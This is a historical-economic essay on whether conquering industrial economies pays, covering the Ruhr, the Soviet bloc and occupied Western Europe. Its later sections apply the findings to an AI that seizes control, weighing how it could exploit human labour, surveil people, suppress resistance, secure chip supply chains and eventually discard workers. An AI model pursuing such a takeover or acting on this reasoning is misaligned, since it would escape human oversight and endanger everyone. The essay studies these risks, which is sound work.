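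Marks (1978), in *The Myths of Reparations*, calculates that the Ruhr occupation made a profit from the start, small at first and considerable once resistance had ended. British officials claimed at the time that it lost money, and the belief lasted. After all expenses, including the cost of the older occupation of the Rhineland, receipts came to nearly 900 million gold marks, close to the billion that Germany was to pay in the first year of the reparations plan that followed. Liberman counts the first phase as a failure and again blames the occupiers' restraint, but he and Marks agree that industrial workers who refused to cooperate could hold down an occupier's income for some months and no longer.

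Workers in the Ruhr could refuse to work because Berlin, outside the occupied zone, was paying them. When the payments stopped, they had to work or go hungry. That fits Liberman's account of why industrial populations give in, although it is hard to say how much was due to French pressure and how much to the collapse of the mark. France then had to give up a profitable occupation for reasons unconnected with the Ruhr. The franc was falling, Paris needed American loans, and the bankers insisted on terms that ruled out further sanctions of this kind. Liberman names dependence on foreign credit as one of the constraints on an occupier. The last French and Belgian troops left the Ruhr in August 1925.

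Liberman also follows Japan's empire from 1910 to 1945. Japan annexed Korea in 1910, seized Manchuria in 1931, and built railways, mines and factories in both. Liberman says of such cases that a conqueror can "farm" a society in the long run. This may well be true, but Korea in 1910 was a country of peasants. Its history shows that an empire can develop a colony and profit from it, which is weak evidence about what happens when a conqueror seizes an economy that is already modern.

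The Soviet Union controlled eastern Europe for more than forty years, and this is the hardest case for Liberman. He finds that Moscow took a great deal from East Germany just after the war and suppressed resistance effectively. It sent in troops on a large scale only three times. Brooks objects that the Soviet Union always kept large forces in the region, and that nobody can say how many were there to face NATO and how many to keep order. Liberman admits he has no firm number for the administrators and spies, but still puts it at a small fraction of the number of troops.

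The subsidies are better documented. A study by the American research institute RAND estimated that the whole Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 per cent of that, or up to 1.9 per cent of national product. In 1988 a report that shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, estimated the yearly subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion. Liberman replies that those allies spent more than this on their own armies, which served Soviet power, but he concedes that the allies' reliability is hard to judge. Moscow had invaded two of them, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and martial law in Poland in 1981 could not have made the Polish army more willing to fight for Moscow.

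Brooks goes too far when he writes that poor returns from the other countries largely offset the early gains from East Germany. Only spending could offset those gains, not low revenue from a country like Romania, so the early extraction was a real gain. From the 1970s at the latest, however, the bloc was probably a net expense, and Liberman himself warned in 1996 that newly opened archives might overturn his conclusion.

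This failure damages his argument more than one in five cases would suggest. In his account, whether conquest pays depends mainly on whether the population resists or collaborates. The Soviet Union was ruthless in eastern Europe and the population mostly stayed quiet, but the empire still eventually lost money. One explanation is that Moscow had to supply cheap fuel and materials to keep people quiet. Another is that it replaced the conquered economies with copies of its own, which also did badly at home, whereas Germany had left French and Dutch firms to run themselves.

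The case also bears on Liberman's remark that occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis if the Allies had not liberated it. Germany extracted resources from Western Europe for four years, while French output fell and coal ran short. Peace would have ended the blockade and eased the shortages, but the only long occupation of industrial countries in his sample began with large gains and ended with subsidies. Germany's gains over four years are therefore weak evidence that it could have kept profiting for fifty.

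### Half of a committed ally

Liberman's rule of thumb is that a surly vassal is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally, which he considers a cautious estimate. Alex Danchev finds it surprisingly high in his Times Higher Education review, *Vassals can be good for you* (1996).

The idea behind it is cumulativity, or how far a conquered economy adds to the conqueror's own. Cumulativity is 100 per cent if he can mobilise the conquered economy as fully as his own, and 50 per cent if he gets half as much from it as he would from an equally large part of his own country. Klemann's totals are enough to calculate cumulativity for western Europe as a whole, including Denmark and Norway.

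Occupied Europe contributed RM 118.2 billion of the RM 413 billion that the war cost Germany, so Germany's own economy supplied RM 295 billion.

The West supplied RM 75.6 billion, or 26 per cent of the RM 295 billion that Germany supplied. But its economy in 1938 was only 86 per cent as large as Germany's. If it had supplied as much as Germany relative to the size of its economy, it would have supplied RM 254 billion (0.86 × 295). It actually supplied 30 per cent of that amount.

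Germany also controlled most of the West for only about 51 of the 64 months between the invasion of Poland and the end of 1944, when the contribution figures stop. Scaling the target down to 51 months gives RM 202 billion, and the West delivered 37 per cent of that. If the cost of the war includes its last months, in 1945, the figure is 40 per cent. Germany held Norway and part of the Netherlands for longer than 51 months, which lowers the percentage slightly.

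| How one measures the West's contribution | % of what an equal share of the German economy gave |
|---|---|
| Adjusted for size | 30 |
| Adjusted for size and months held | 37 |
| The same, plus a third of all unpaid booty and forced labour | 41 |
| Adjusted for size and months held, with western output a quarter below its pre-war level | 50 |
| Adjusted for size and months held, less 30 per cent for the cost of control | 26 |

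The third and fourth figures rest on assumptions. Nobody knows what part of the booty and forced labour came from the West, and a quarter is only a plausible average for the fall in output, since output fell much more in France than in the Netherlands. The 30 per cent for control comes from applying the Belgian estimate of garrison costs to the other countries.

A rougher calculation provides a check on the result. France and the Netherlands gave up 27 or 28 per cent of their pre-war output a year, while the major powers put 50 to 70 per cent of their national incomes into the war. Dividing the first share by the second gives a cumulativity of 39 to 56 per cent.

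Liberman's estimate of half is therefore about right as a share of what the occupied economies produced during the war. It is too high as a share of what they produced before the conquest, which was closer to two-fifths before subtracting the cost of control and a quarter after. The estimate is of the right order, but it is not cautious. Even a quarter was an enormous gain, because the conquered economy was nearly as large as Germany's own.

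The comparison with an ally also makes conquest look better than it was, because an ally sends soldiers, while the occupied West sent Germany few and tied down many German ones. Germany had to supply officials, police and, from 1942, coal that its own factories needed, whereas an ally mobilises itself. However, the sum undervalues the work of French prisoners of war, which hardly appears in the payments.

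Danchev objects more basically that so narrow a sense of "profitability" is misleading. The invasion of Belgium in 1914 brought Britain into the war. Japan's advance into South-East Asia led to a war with the United States that Japan could not win, and Soviet rule in eastern Europe led to NATO and an arms race. Hitler got his tribute but lost everything to a stronger coalition. Danchev concludes that conquest does not pay from a wider historical point of view.

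Danchev takes the list from Liberman's book, so Liberman would agree about the facts. Liberman leaves these costs out on purpose, and Brooks explains why the narrow question is still worth asking. Expansionist states have no economic reason to attack an industrial country that would be worthless to them once conquered. If it would be valuable, only armies, alliances and the cost of war itself deter them, so a government that wrongly believes conquest doesn't pay may disarm too readily.

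### Whether easy conquests make easy subjects

Brooks also questions how Liberman chose his cases. Liberman includes only cases in which a conqueror defeated a country and then held it firmly enough to attempt extraction. That excludes countries whose people fought too hard for invaders to gain such control, such as Britain in 1940, Vietnam between 1946 and 1975, and Afghanistan in the 1980s. If the same national spirit both keeps invaders out and makes occupation difficult, the sample consists of the countries least likely to resist. France fell in six weeks, so it is unsurprising that the French also paid the Germans, but the British might have behaved quite differently under occupation.

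How fast a country falls is a poor measure of its people's will to resist. Belgium and the Netherlands fell quickly because they were small and next to Germany. France had fought for more than four years in the First World War, at enormous cost, and lost in 1940 mainly because of what happened to its armies in a few weeks of May. Yugoslavia surrendered after eleven days in April 1941 but then produced one of the largest partisan movements in Europe, while Denmark, which also fell easily, stayed comparatively quiet.

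Germany itself is an even better counterexample. The Germans were strongly nationalist and fought until the Red Army was in the middle of Berlin, but then offered the occupying powers almost no armed resistance. Brooks accepts that the Soviet Union extracted more from East Germany than from any of its other conquests.

These examples don't remove the selection problem. By 1945 Germany was exhausted, with millions of its soldiers dead or in captivity, so its later quiet may be a poor guide to how a country that loses early with its manpower intact would behave. Yugoslavia had mountains, and its occupiers set its peoples against one another. No one has occupied Britain since it industrialized. Selection probably makes Liberman's cases somewhat easier than the average industrial country would be, but there is no sign that it accounts for the whole result.

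### Whether it would pay today

Most of Brooks's article is about the economy since 1945. He accepts that Liberman has weakened the quagmire view, but argues that conquest of the most advanced countries would now yield less even if their people did not resist.

One reason is that more of their wealth lies in what people know. Skilled people can flee, although Brooks concedes that a conqueror who strikes fast and closes the borders will catch most of them. Those he catches are harder to move than machines. In 1940 Germany could carry off a machine tool and expect a German mechanic to run it. A modern production line may be of little use without the staff who learned to operate it, and a conqueror who can resettle a few hundred scientists cannot resettle the workforce of a whole industry.

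Knowledge workers are also harder to supervise. A foreman can see whether a miner is digging, but not whether an engineer staring at a screen is solving a problem or deliberately wasting time. The conqueror will therefore want to supervise engineers closely, which tends to stifle new ideas.

New ideas also need investors. The economist Mancur Olson described an external invader as a "roving bandit", who has a short time horizon and faces no law or election that could hold him to a promise. Investors cannot trust his promise not to confiscate a successful new firm, so they stop funding risky ventures. The invader can supply the capital himself, but then he cannot invest it in his own economy.

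The arguments about innovation depend on how long the conqueror means to stay. Germany wanted lorries in 1942 and would not have cared whether French firms had designed better ones by 1960. An occupier who needs four years of output can use the designs, machines and skills that already exist. If the occupier hopes to rule for forty years, the loss grows every year, and Brooks himself expects the damage to be greatest over the long term. Losses in the Soviet bloc did grow over time, although central planning would have held back innovation there whoever ruled.

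His other main argument concerns how firms had begun to spread production over many countries. Yearly flows of foreign direct investment, by which firms set up or buy operations abroad, grew from about $60 billion in 1985 to $315 billion in 1995, and by the mid-1990s about a third of world trade took place inside firms. Technology spread in the same way. By one count, new alliances between firms in computing and biotechnology rose from 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s.

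If a country builds 100 cars a day, each worth 20,000 marks, a conqueror who seizes every stage of production gets goods worth 2 million marks a day. If the country makes only the gearboxes, worth 2,000 marks each, he gets 100 gearboxes a day and no cars. To make cars, he can build the missing factories, convert others or buy the parts abroad, all at a cost that Germany largely avoided in 1940. He can instead sell the gearboxes, but the car firm that buys them has reason to fear bombing, sanctions and confiscation, and will look for another supplier. Brooks adds that this dispersal of production across countries has gone furthest in electronics, computing and transport equipment, on which modern armed forces depend most.

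Money is even easier to move. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its forces searched the banks' computers and found that the money had already been transferred abroad electronically.

The occupation of France in the 1940s gives this argument some support, because the loss of imported coal and materials cut French output sharply. But that was a simple form of dependence, since people can burn wood instead of coal or weave with artificial fibre. A missing microchip is much harder to replace. A conqueror who seized several neighbouring countries at once, as Germany did, would capture more of each supply chain, but hardly all of it.

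Brooks says that none of these arguments is decisive alone. He derives them from economic theory and trade statistics because nobody has conquered such a country. They make a good case that an advanced economy would yield a smaller share of its output to a conqueror now than in 1940, but they do not show that the yield would fall below the cost of collecting it. A large part of any rich economy is still food, electricity, transport, building and repair, which people produce where they live.

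Rising wages are another reason to expect less from conquest. Occupation takes a lot of soldiers, and in a rich country each of them could be earning good money at home. The gain per soldier is

N × e × y − c

where N is the number of inhabitants for each occupying soldier, e the share of income the occupier takes, y their income per head, and c what the soldier costs. Suppose that one soldier controls 50 people, that the occupier takes a quarter of their income, and that a soldier costs three times the average income in his own country. If the conquered people are as rich as the conqueror's, each soldier brings in 12.5 average incomes and costs 3. If they are a tenth as rich, he brings in 1.25 and still costs 3.

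On these invented numbers, conquest stops paying once the victim's income falls below about a quarter of the conqueror's. Growth has therefore made it pointless for rich states to occupy poor ones for their labour and crops. Growth protects rich countries less, because their output rises along with the soldier's wage. In this calculation, they are protected by a lower e, if Brooks is right about knowledge and supply chains, or by a lower N, if their people resist more than the French and Dutch did.

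Russia's occupation of eastern and southern Ukraine is not a clean test of these arguments. Armies have fought over much of that territory for years, destroying plants and driving out workers, so its economic history is more like that of the occupied East from 1941 to 1944 than that of the Netherlands.

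## Whether an AI in control would use the existing economy

Every conqueror in Liberman's sample already had an economy of its own. Even during the occupation, Germany's own farms and factories covered about three-quarters of the cost of its war. An artificial intelligence (AI) that gained power over people would start without such an economy. It would depend on people to make its chips, repair the buildings that house them, and operate the power stations that supply their electricity. It would therefore have to keep human industry working, at least until it had built an industry that could run without people.

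Writers on AI risk usually raise this point when they ask whether an AI could survive the end of humanity. AI Impacts, a research group, argued that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself too. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), written by a RAND scientist for Scientific American, lists the ability to survive without human support among the things an AI would need to cause extinction. An AI that wanted to rule people rather than kill them would depend on their work for the same reasons.

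### Shulman's account

Carl Shulman, who studies the economics and risks of advanced AI, gave an early statement of the choice in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that people could still physically destroy the servers of an AI that had escaped their control until it either controlled human society or had industry that did not depend on humans. An AI that controls society can leave the factories to their human workers, as Germany did in France, while one with its own industry does not need those factories or workers.

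Shulman thought people might build much of the automated industry themselves, because governments and companies would want what it produced. Patel asked whether an AI's dependence on long supply chains would protect people. Shulman thought this dependence would help a little against an early takeover, but would mainly be useful because it gave governments a chance to regulate AI beforehand.

His historical cases were mostly colonial. He described how the Spanish conquistadors overthrew the Aztecs with the help of local allies, a comparison Kokotajlo also draws in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Patel added the East India Company, and the two discussed the American wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Vietnam. They did not discuss a wartime occupation of an industrial country. Their cases are about how a small force gains power, or fails to keep order, and have little to do with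 how much an occupier can extract from a modern economy.

Patel came closest to Liberman's question when he suggested that colonisers spared conquered populations because much of a region's value lay in its people, and that an AI might not have that reason to spare them. Shulman replied that it would depend, then discussed conflicts between rival AIs.

### Using people to build the robots

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, described how an AI might use the human economy first and replace it later. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, he imagined a rich company that had built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The company would buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, because cars and robots need similar parts and materials. It would also pay millions of people to work in special economic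 zones. The AI could watch unskilled workers through their phones and tell them where to put each part. Kokotajlo compared this stage to a wartime economy. The robots would then take over more of the work and build more factories.

Humans have already begun some of this conversion. Tesla is converting a former car plant in Fremont, California, to humanoid robot production, according to HumanoidMegaHub (2026), an industry news site.

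Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, likewise begin with a phase in which AI directs human workers. *The industrial explosion* estimates that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Nothing in occupied Europe came near that. Even in the Dutch boom, industrial jobs grew by only 17 per cent between 1938 and 1941. But German officials introduced few better methods, so the Dutch case cannot show how much a more capable manager would have achieved.

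### How many people an AI still needs

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, proposed calling a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. It would have to maintain power stations and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. She thinks AIs might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She also considers it plausible that AIs could take and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks, which would be the closest equivalent to an occupation.

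Cotra and Lee disagree about the answer in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives a median estimate of 50 years. He thinks robots will do 99 per cent of many jobs long before they can do the last 1 per cent, and that people will have to be on site to do the rest. For example, an AI that needed metal from a mine in Chile would need a person at that mine.

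Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the work of tens of millions of people, perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the world's more than three billion workers. By 1943, half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort. An AI that only wanted to keep running could therefore ask much less of people than Germany did, and would give them less reason to resist. The guess may be too low, though. It is hard to say where the supply chain for chips ends, since the technicians in a chip plant also need farmers, builders and doctors.

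Robots are still far from replacing that many people. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counts a record 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories, but Lee points out that robots bolted to a factory floor need someone to bring them parts and repair them. Humanoid robots could in principle do those jobs. Makers shipped more than 38,000 of them in the first three quarters of 2026, including 16,000 in the third, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

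Few humanoid robots do industrial work. Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that over 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and data collection. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots.

Shipments in that half-year were nearly four times those of a year earlier. At the third-quarter rate, makers produce about 64,000 humanoids a year. If that rate quadrupled every year, it would pass 16 million a year in four years, a significant number compared with Cotra's tens of millions of people. This estimate extrapolates from a single year's growth and treats a robot as equal to a worker. Lee doubts both steps, because a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week is not worth much.

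### Obedient officials and cheap surveillance

None of these writers applies the figures from occupied Europe to AI. Doing so would mean extrapolating from one human government's rule over other people to a kind of ruler that has never existed.

The evidence on administration suggests that an AI that chose to keep the existing economy could control it with few staff. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, fewer than 40,000 German officers, unfit or too old for the front, administered all of France until 1943. That is about one officer for every thousand inhabitants, and an AI could give instructions without posting anyone.

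But French officials were obeying a French government, and Germany had leverage over that government because it held French prisoners of war. The occupation offers no evidence on how an AI would gain such leverage, or on whether officials would obey a machine as readily as they obeyed their own government. An AI would be in a position more like Germany's if it ruled through a human government than if it gave orders in its own name.

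Lee hopes that people would refuse to wear cameras and earpieces or to do exactly what an AI told them. The French and Dutch tolerated a great deal, but most kept ordinary jobs, in ordinary firms, and the occupier seldom told them how to do their work. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a ruler who directed their every movement.

Shulman argued to Patel that American forces in Afghanistan and Vietnam could destroy any fixed position, but that moral and legal limits and concern for their reputation kept them from suppressing insurgents. He argued that an AI would be good at suppressing insurgents because it could analyse sound and pictures from billions of phones. Liberman had said much the same about video cameras and data banks.

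The German accounts allow a rough estimate of what this would be worth. If surveillance had made troops, officials and police unnecessary, Germany would have kept all of the RM 56.4 billion it took from the three countries by March 1944, instead of about RM 39.8 billion. Eliminating the French black market would have added at most RM 4.6 billion more. Together these savings would have raised the gain by about half, but French factories would still have been short of coal.

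Surveillance might also answer part of Brooks's objection that a conqueror can't tell whether an engineer is thinking or wasting time, because an AI that understood the work could check the results. But an AI that could check all of an engineer's work could probably do most of it, so the better an AI could supervise engineers this way, the less it would need them.

Work that depends on unwritten knowledge is harder to supervise. Lee's example is the people in Taiwan's chip plants who know which settings a particular machine needs. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. An AI that relied on such people might not notice what they were holding back. Cotra expects this protection to fade, because companies will profit from training AI on these tasks and a capable enough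 AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

### Chips in place of coal

Germany's experience suggests that shortages of materials would hinder an AI more than strikes or sabotage. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92 per cent of the world's most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

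An AI that controlled part of the world without these two firms would be in much the same position as Germany in 1941. It could run on the chips it already had, as French and Dutch factories ran on their stocks for the first year or so. After that, its output would depend on what it could make or buy. Substitutes would be much harder to find than they were for coal or cotton, which is a reason to control the whole supply chain rather than a single captured country.

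An AI that controlled the whole world would face no blockade, but it would still have to keep mines, refineries, ships and power stations working together across many countries. Germany did this badly even within western Europe. Much of the trouble came from rivalry between German offices and from the rule that Germans came first, and an AI need not repeat those mistakes. The occupation therefore shows that the supply problem exists, but not how well a better planner would solve it.

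### Outside enemies and the time available

Foreign armies, rather than the occupied people, ended the German occupation. Liberman thought it might have lasted without their intervention. In the passage quoted by Times Higher Education, he adds the condition that the German army stayed loyal and brutal. This supports Shulman's view that a rebellion after an AI takeover would come too late, and that people would have to prevent the takeover itself.

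An AI might also have outside enemies, such as states it did not control or other AIs. Shulman pointed out that large server farms are easy to find and most vulnerable early on. Enemies also give a conqueror less time. Germany gave up its plan to run down French industry only when it faced a long war. An AI with strong rivals would likewise have good reason to use existing factories, while one without rivals could spend years building its own.

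How long the existing economy would be worth having depends on how fast a machine economy could grow. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that fully automated physical output would double about once a year. Suppose a machine economy starts at a thousandth of the size of the human economy, the human economy stays the same size, and the AI can take 28 per cent of human output a year as tribute, the share Germany took of pre-war Dutch output. The machine economy would produce more than the tribute after about eight years and match the human economy after about ten. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks. If it doubled every three weeks, it would overtake the tribute in under six months.

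With yearly doubling, the existing economy would be the main source of supply for longer than the German occupation lasted, so the German evidence covers only the first part of that period.

### When the ruler no longer needs the workers

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He expects that to change once AI can do that work more cheaply, even if every AI does what its owner wants.

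Carvalho also worries about human rulers rather than a rogue AI. He argues that robots and capable AI would end the mutual dependence between owners of capital and workers, and that the closest precedent for the worst outcome is the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. The occupied West fits that precedent poorly, because Germany wanted the French and Dutch economies to keep running much as they had before. Colonialism is the better comparison for a ruler who wants the land and has little use for the people on it.

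An AI could need human workers at first and later stop needing them. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides this change into three thresholds. At "adequacy", machines can produce something in an industry without people, however slowly. At "parity", removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Until adequacy, a ruler who lost all his workers would lose everything they made, so he would have to keep enough of them alive and working. Beyond supremacy, he would have no economic reason to keep them at their jobs.

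He might still let them live, since it would take few of his resources. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman calculates that sunlight could sustain about a million watts of energy use per person. People now use a few thousand watts each, so supporting everyone at that level would take less than 1 per cent of the total. Duvenaud agrees that supporting people could take few resources for a long time, but he fears what will happen when a growing machine economy runs short of land or power and people have to compete with it.

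German policy gives his argument some support. Germany generally treated workers it needed better than people it considered useless, although being useful did not save the Jews. But Germany's demand for foreign workers grew for most of the war, so the occupation does not show how a ruler treats people who have obeyed him once he stops needing them, which is the case that matters most here.

The contrast between West and East suggests that people obey more readily when they expect the ruler to leave them alone in return. Workers who expected the ruler to discard them once the robots were ready would only delay this by obeying, and they would have the most power to resist while he still needed them. Kokotajlo's sequence, in which people build the robots that replace them, would be easiest to carry out if the workers did not expect to be discarded, or if each of them needed the wages too much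 to refuse.
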